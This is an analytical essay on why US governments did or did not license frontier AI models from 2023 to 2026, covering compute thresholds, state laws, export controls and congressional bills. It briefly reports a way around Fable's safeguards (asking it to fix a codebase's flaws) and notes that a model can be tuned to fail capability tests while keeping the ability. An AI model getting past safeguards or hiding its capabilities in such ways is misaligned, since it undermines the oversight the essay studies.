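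The newest problem is the compute developers use after training. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or tries a problem many times and picks the best answer. Ansari suggests that a capability otherwise requiring 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out, however, that many current techniques stop helping after a certain point. It suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ for models specially trained to benefit from extra compute during use.

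Officials would also have to trust the developer's figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither Biden's order nor the European Union's AI Act included an independent technical way to check how much compute a company had used. An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and few complied, according to the California report.

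Most of this research still finds a use for compute thresholds. Ansari considers them a good first screen but not a complete system of regulation, and the California report also advises against using compute alone. The EU's law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but regulators can also consider other evidence, such as test results or whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to dangerous models below the threshold.

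### Whom the California and New York laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the training-compute threshold from Biden's order and added a revenue test. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have additional duties. The law therefore covers a small company with a very powerful model but not a large company with only weak ones.

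The California Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update these definitions. This process is slower than the one in Biden's order, which allowed the Commerce Department to change the threshold itself, but it leaves the decision with elected lawmakers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

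Neither state requires a license. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to begin with transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. The case for Biden's reporting rule was much the same. In both states, legislators agreed on which developers to cover, but they did not have to decide what result a model must achieve before its release.

### Safety tests as a legal standard

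Safety tests are in some ways a better basis for legal decisions than compute. They measure something closer to the actual danger, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat them. Their main disadvantage is that nobody can run them until the model exists. A law could therefore use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what happens next.

Test results can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Guha and colleagues warn that a model may score well because its training data included the test questions, and that a developer who wants to avoid regulation could adjust a model to fail a test without removing the ability being tested. The California report adds that people may mistake early test results for a guarantee of safety. It recommends that companies disclose how long outside testers had with a model, how much access they got and who paid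 them.

Lawmakers have mostly avoided setting a passing score. Even Hawley and Blumenthal left one out of their 2025 bill.

GPT-6 Astra shows why a passing score is so hard to set. OpenAI released the model without being sure whether it had reached the company's own "Critical" threshold, and a licensing law would have needed a rule for such cases. If the law required the company to prove that its model was safe, as a drug maker must, officials would have had to refuse the license or demand stronger safeguards. They would have had to allow the release if the government instead had to prove that the model was dangerous.

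## Which explanation fits the record

The legal explanation concerns whether the White House could require licenses in 2023, and the industry and uncertainty explanations concern whether it wanted to. All three could be partly right. But if the White House did not want licenses, it would never have had to find out whether the law allowed them. It may therefore have lacked the legal power to require licenses without that being the reason it did not adopt them.

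The comparison should therefore include a fourth explanation, that Biden's officials opposed licensing on the merits. They may have thought it would harm innovation and competition more than it would improve safety. This explanation differs from the others only if they would have rejected licensing even with a clear statute, a willing industry and reliable tests.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
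|---|---|---|
| No statute | The White House requires licenses where a statute allows them, and asks Congress for the power where none does | It has a usable licensing power and leaves it alone |
| Industry opposition | Rules get weaker after companies object | It imposes a costly license over the objections of large companies |
| Uncertainty | Licenses come first where officials can say what needs one and when to refuse, and spread as tests improve | Officials hold models back without any agreed standard |
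| Opposition on the merits | No licenses, even after the other obstacles have gone | It asks Congress for licensing power, or uses such a power once it has one |

Legal limits best explain why the 2023 order contained no general licensing program. They explain less well why the White House also passed up the partial licenses that existing statutes might have supported. For that decision, the evidence favors uncertainty over industry pressure as the explanation, though the White House may have opposed licensing on the merits. More than one thing changed in each case that tests these explanations, so none isolates a single cause.

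### The 2025 export rule for model weights

A week before it left office, the Biden administration did require export licenses for some AI models. The Commerce Department's January 2025 export regulation, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly limited sales of advanced chips to other countries, but it also created a control category for model weights. A company would have needed a license to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open ones.

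The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave Commerce the authority to require these licenses. The same administration that had only asked for reports in 2023 required licenses when it acted under a law that provided for them, as the legal explanation predicts. It issued the rule even though Nvidia and Oracle had publicly attacked it, which counts against the idea that officials were unwilling to oppose large technology companies. Commerce was also able to define which models needed a license.

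An export license mostly depends on who will receive the item and where, so reviewers did not have to decide whether a model was safe enough for the public. The rule therefore avoided the hardest problem in the uncertainty explanation. Industry pressure was also weaker than it looks. Nvidia and Oracle objected mainly to the limits on chips, developers of closed models rarely give their weights to outsiders, and the administration had only a week left in office, so it had little reason to fear opposition.

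The timing counts against the legal explanation. The export statute was already five years old when Biden signed his order in October 2023, yet Commerce took almost 15 more months to apply it to model weights. A lack of legal authority cannot explain that delay. Officials may have needed the time to write a complicated rule, or they may not have known in 2023 which models to cover.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind all of it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department's reason, that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. The statute had not changed, so the reversal was a policy choice. But the chip limits caused most of the controversy, and the category for weights may have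 been rescinded only because it was in the same rule.

Commerce's internal drafts from 2023 and 2024 would show when officials first proposed controlling model weights and who resisted. If lawyers advised in 2023 that the export statute could not cover weights, the legal explanation would be much stronger. If they approved the idea and technical staff then failed to agree on a threshold, uncertainty would explain the delay better.

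### Did the Biden White House ask Congress for a licensing law?

If Biden lacked the power to require AI licenses, he could have asked Congress for it. When he signed the AI order, he said that Congress still needed to act, but he asked for a data privacy law, not a licensing law. In his State of the Union address in March 2024, he asked for a ban on using AI to impersonate people's voices, a request that also did not involve licensing.

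These speeches do not settle whether the White House asked Congress for licensing power. It could have asked privately, by sending draft text to a committee or by helping the staff of Blumenthal and Hawley turn their framework into a bill. Whether it did either is still unknown. The answer is among the most important evidence for comparing the explanations, because if the White House asked for this power, it did not oppose licensing on the merits.

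If the White House never asked Congress for licensing power, law and politics might still explain why. A licensing bill had little chance in a divided Congress. Asking for new power over AI models could also have backfired in court, because critics of the reporting rule could have cited the request as evidence that the president did not already have that power.

The Office of Management and Budget clears agencies' legislative proposals before they go to Congress, so its files should contain any formal licensing proposal. Emails between the White House and the offices of Blumenthal, Hawley and Schumer would show an informal one. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request records from Biden's White House starting in January 2030, though confidential advice to the president can stay closed for up to seven more years. Reed, Buchanan or Prabhakar could answer sooner if a committee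 or a journalist asked them.

### An "FDA for AI," May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities, and officials in Trump's White House began planning a government review of such models. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the planned review to the FDA's approval of new drugs, which would make it a form of licensing if he meant the comparison literally.

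Hassett's colleagues did not agree on the "FDA for AI" proposal. Görgen (2026) describes two factions in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, saw the AI model Mythos as a national security emergency. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March and still co-chaired his council of science advisers, saw American AI as an asset to be protected from regulators. Sacks argued that Chinese and other models would have similar hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen the country's computer systems and leave its AI companies alone. Even Wiles reportedly played down Hassett's comparison to the FDA inside the administration.

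The draft order that leaked later in May was much milder than drug approval. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full text. The National Security Agency (NSA) would run a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 90 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The draft stated that nothing in the section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

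Trump was due to sign it on Thursday, May 21. According to *Washington Post* reporting that Görgen cites, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks each spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Trump then postponed the signing. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks had reportedly made the same argument to him and warned that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory.

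Trump signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later. The final text (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) closely follows the draft, and the sentence about licensing is identical. The main change was a shorter period for government access, down from 90 days to 30.

This is the best evidence that industry pressure can weaken a White House AI policy. If three calls could delay a voluntary review, a license would have had little chance that week. But industry pressure may not fully explain the delay. Politico reported that several leading chief executives could not come to the ceremony and planned to send deputies, which may have annoyed the president. Sacks had opposed such rules all along and held an official post, so his call was partly another attempt to win an internal argument his side had lost. The industry was also divided, since Musk owned a competitor of the companies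 with the most advanced models.

Trump was also under pressure to sign the order. Steve Bannon, a longtime ally, and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to urge him to do so and to call for more oversight of dangerous models.

The episode is weaker evidence about 2023, because a different group of officials produced Biden's order and the public record contains no comparable set of calls before he signed it. Notes of the May 2026 conversations, or testimony from Wiles or Sacks, could establish why Trump hesitated and who asked for the shorter period. For 2023, investigators would need White House visitor records and drafts of the order from the weeks before October 30 to see whether officials dropped a stronger provision after meeting with a company.

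### Was the disclaimer about law or policy?

The sentence about licensing in Trump's order could be a legal precaution. No statute gave the president a general power to license AI models, and a court might have struck down a review that looked compulsory. The drafters made the review harder to challenge by stating that it was voluntary.

Policy preference explains the wording better. Another part of the order already required officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law," which was enough to keep them within their legal powers. The longer sentence mainly reassured companies and their allies. Görgen reports that Sacks was still worried after officials had rewritten the draft to rule out mandatory licensing. The order's introduction also criticized "overly burdensome regulation" and the rules of the previous administration.

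The White House could have asked Congress for a statute in its March 2026 recommendations. Instead, it opposed any new regulatory body for AI and favored existing agencies and industry standards, according to Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators*. If only a lack of legal authority had held the administration back, it would have asked for more power. This argument is weakened by the fact that the recommendations came out a month before the Mythos announcement, after which some officials evidently changed their minds.

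Testing had also improved since 2023. By Görgen's count, Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, had done 40 pre-release evaluations of models. The order also planned an official measure of when a model became dangerous enough to need special treatment. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes that measure as necessary for a workable mandatory system and a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. If missing tests had been the only obstacle, this would have been the time to propose a license, at least for models with dangerous hacking abilities. But a hacking test would not have covered biological weapons, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order did not itself define "covered frontier model."

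The Justice Department reviews proposed executive orders for form and legality. Its advice on the early drafts, together with the versions written between Hassett's remark and the leak, would show why the disclaimer was included. If lawyers removed a mandatory review from the drafts, that would support the legal explanation, while removal by Wiles or Sacks would point to opposition on the merits.

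### Eighteen days of export licensing, June 2026

The disclaimer applied only to its own section of the order, and another provision left agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, on June 12, Commerce used one of those powers to require Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

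The order covered people inside the United States too, and Anthropic turned both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a workaround, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models.

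Commerce used the same kind of private letter it had sent to Nvidia in 2022, but it had never sent one this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter covered nearly all foreigners. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, but a customer who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights or code. Commerce had also long classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

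Commerce would probably respond that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model on them. The essay argues that this response is unconvincing because, under the export rules, giving a program's machine-readable version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

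A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. On June 26 Commerce allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos to a small group of approved organizations, and on June 30 it withdrew the license requirement for both Mythos and Claude Fable 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter telling Anthropic that a license was "no longer required."

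For 18 days, the government required a license for two American models. It used the same 2018 law that Biden's officials had in 2023, which is strong evidence against the claim that the law completely barred licensing. A White House willing to risk a lawsuit could quickly block a closed model, but it could not have built a lasting program on such a weak reading of the statute. The method would also have been least useful against a company that published its weights, because export rules generally exempt published software.

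Commerce also acted without a public standard for approval. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a license. Licensing was still possible despite this uncertainty, but the decisions looked arbitrary, as a cautious official in 2023 might have feared.

The industry explanation fits this case poorly too, since the order shut down a leading company's best products. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry now missed Biden's style of regulation. But Anthropic was an unusual target. The Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Adam Thierer thought the administration's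 priority had become "taking down Anthropic," according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). If he was right, the order reflects hostility to one company and is weak evidence of how the government treats the industry.

Commerce's file on the June 12 letter would help distinguish between these motives. It should show what evidence officials had, whether they considered similar action against OpenAI or Google, and whether the department's lawyers thought the order would survive a court challenge.

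### Is the voluntary framework a license in practice?

OpenAI also went through government review that month. On June 26 it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but was limiting it at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad release. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that Trump's order required, but they did not publish it.

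Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, is the best-known critic of this arrangement. In his October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, he calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system." He points out that because the framework is secret, outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may read it or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

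In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner reports that the government shut down one company's models and asked a second company to hold back a release, which it then approved. He argues that the action against Anthropic became an implicit threat to every other developer. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts. He warns that a secret system could let a president favor companies his family had invested in, or give one political party early access to a new model.

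The claim has support outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favors less regulation, had described Trump's order as a disguised licensing system in June.

The administration says that participation is voluntary and that the order creates no mandatory license. In June, Axios reported that the White House opposed regulating AI, but also described a series of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. No provision in the order penalizes a developer for staying out, so participation is legally voluntary. But the text does not settle Conner's practical question of what the government would do to a company that refused.

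According to Stratfor, OpenAI said publicly that it went along because this kind of process was the best way to get wider access later, but that it should not become the long-term default. Companies can also have selfish reasons to join a voluntary program, such as better relations with a large customer. Conner infers the threat of an export order from the sequence of events, and he cites no message in which an official warned OpenAI of one.

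Anthropic faced a license requirement from June 12 to June 30. OpenAI faced something close to one, since it waited for approval and accepted conditions, though no known law required it to. Whether the arrangement since August counts as licensing depends on a document that the public cannot read. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* on December 4 that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

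Biden's White House also had informal influence in 2023. Within a few months, it had persuaded seven companies to make safety commitments. It could have asked them to wait for its approval before each release, but it did not make that a term of the commitments. Officials may have opposed such control, thought it improper without a statute, or doubted that companies would agree without a credible threat behind the request.

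The framework and the June 2026 messages between OpenAI and the government would show how voluntary the reviews were, as would the treatment of a developer that released a covered model without taking part.

### The 2026 bills in Congress

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 trying to write the statute that neither administration had. Their first proposals were closer to Biden's reporting rule than to a license. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

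The pair followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act. This version would have licensed the independent organizations that check developers' safety work (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Developers themselves would have had to publish reports on their models and disclose serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The events of the summer increased support for a power to stop AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to require a reliable way to shut AI systems down. Lieu's office complained in its announcement that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

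Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, began negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a legal duty to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. They disagreed about who should test the models.

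Cruz's participation is remarkable because he had invited Altman in 2025 to condemn approval before release. But the senators had not published a text when *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the negotiations had stalled. Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

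The strongest bills came after the November election. Hashim and colleagues describe three that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a full licensing bill, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on such organizations and now includes a power to block models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

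The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government testers inside AI companies. They would check models before internal use as well as before public release, covering a gap in plans that license only releases. Models would have to meet government standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

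| Proposal | Power over a model's release | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | None central to the plan, which relied on transparency and testing | Draft of June 4, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
| Kill switch bill (Lieu and Moran) | Systems must have a way to shut down | Introduced in the summer |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Government could block unsafe models, subject to court challenge | No published text; talks had stalled by September 29 |
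| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Government could block dangerous models | Revised by December 4; Obernolte not formally a sponsor of the new version |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Commerce secretary could block models | Outline on November 19, then a discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Approval required before release | Introduced by December 4 |

Congress had enacted none of these by December 5, 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass by early January, when the current Congress ends. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could still veto a bill.

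The bills support the legal explanation's central claim. Lawmakers of both parties would have less reason to create a power to block models if a president already had a clear one. Lieu and Moran cited the awkwardness of the export order as a reason to act. But a new statute can also restrain a president who is using existing powers too freely, which is part of what Conner wants. A bill therefore does not prove that its sponsors think current law gives the government no power.

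Congress can write a licensing bill before the tests are finished. The SAFE AI Act, for example, leaves the standards to the government and allows time to prepare them. Anthropic has proposed numbers for the hardest part of the problem, deciding when officials may refuse a model. Its confidential draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Officials would still have to predict whether a model could cause that much harm.

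Lawmakers were willing to go ahead with unfinished standards in 2026, but by then they had seen Mythos, the export order and several break-ins by AI models. In 2023 they had mostly seen chatbots, so Congress might not have been able to pass the same bill then.

If the White House formally supported the MONITOR Act, that would suggest Trump's administration had been waiting for legal authority. If it opposed the bill while continuing to approve releases one at a time, it more likely preferred a power without fixed rules. For Biden's administration, the closest comparable evidence would be any comments that the White House or Commerce sent to Blumenthal and Hawley on their licensing framework in the autumn of 2023.
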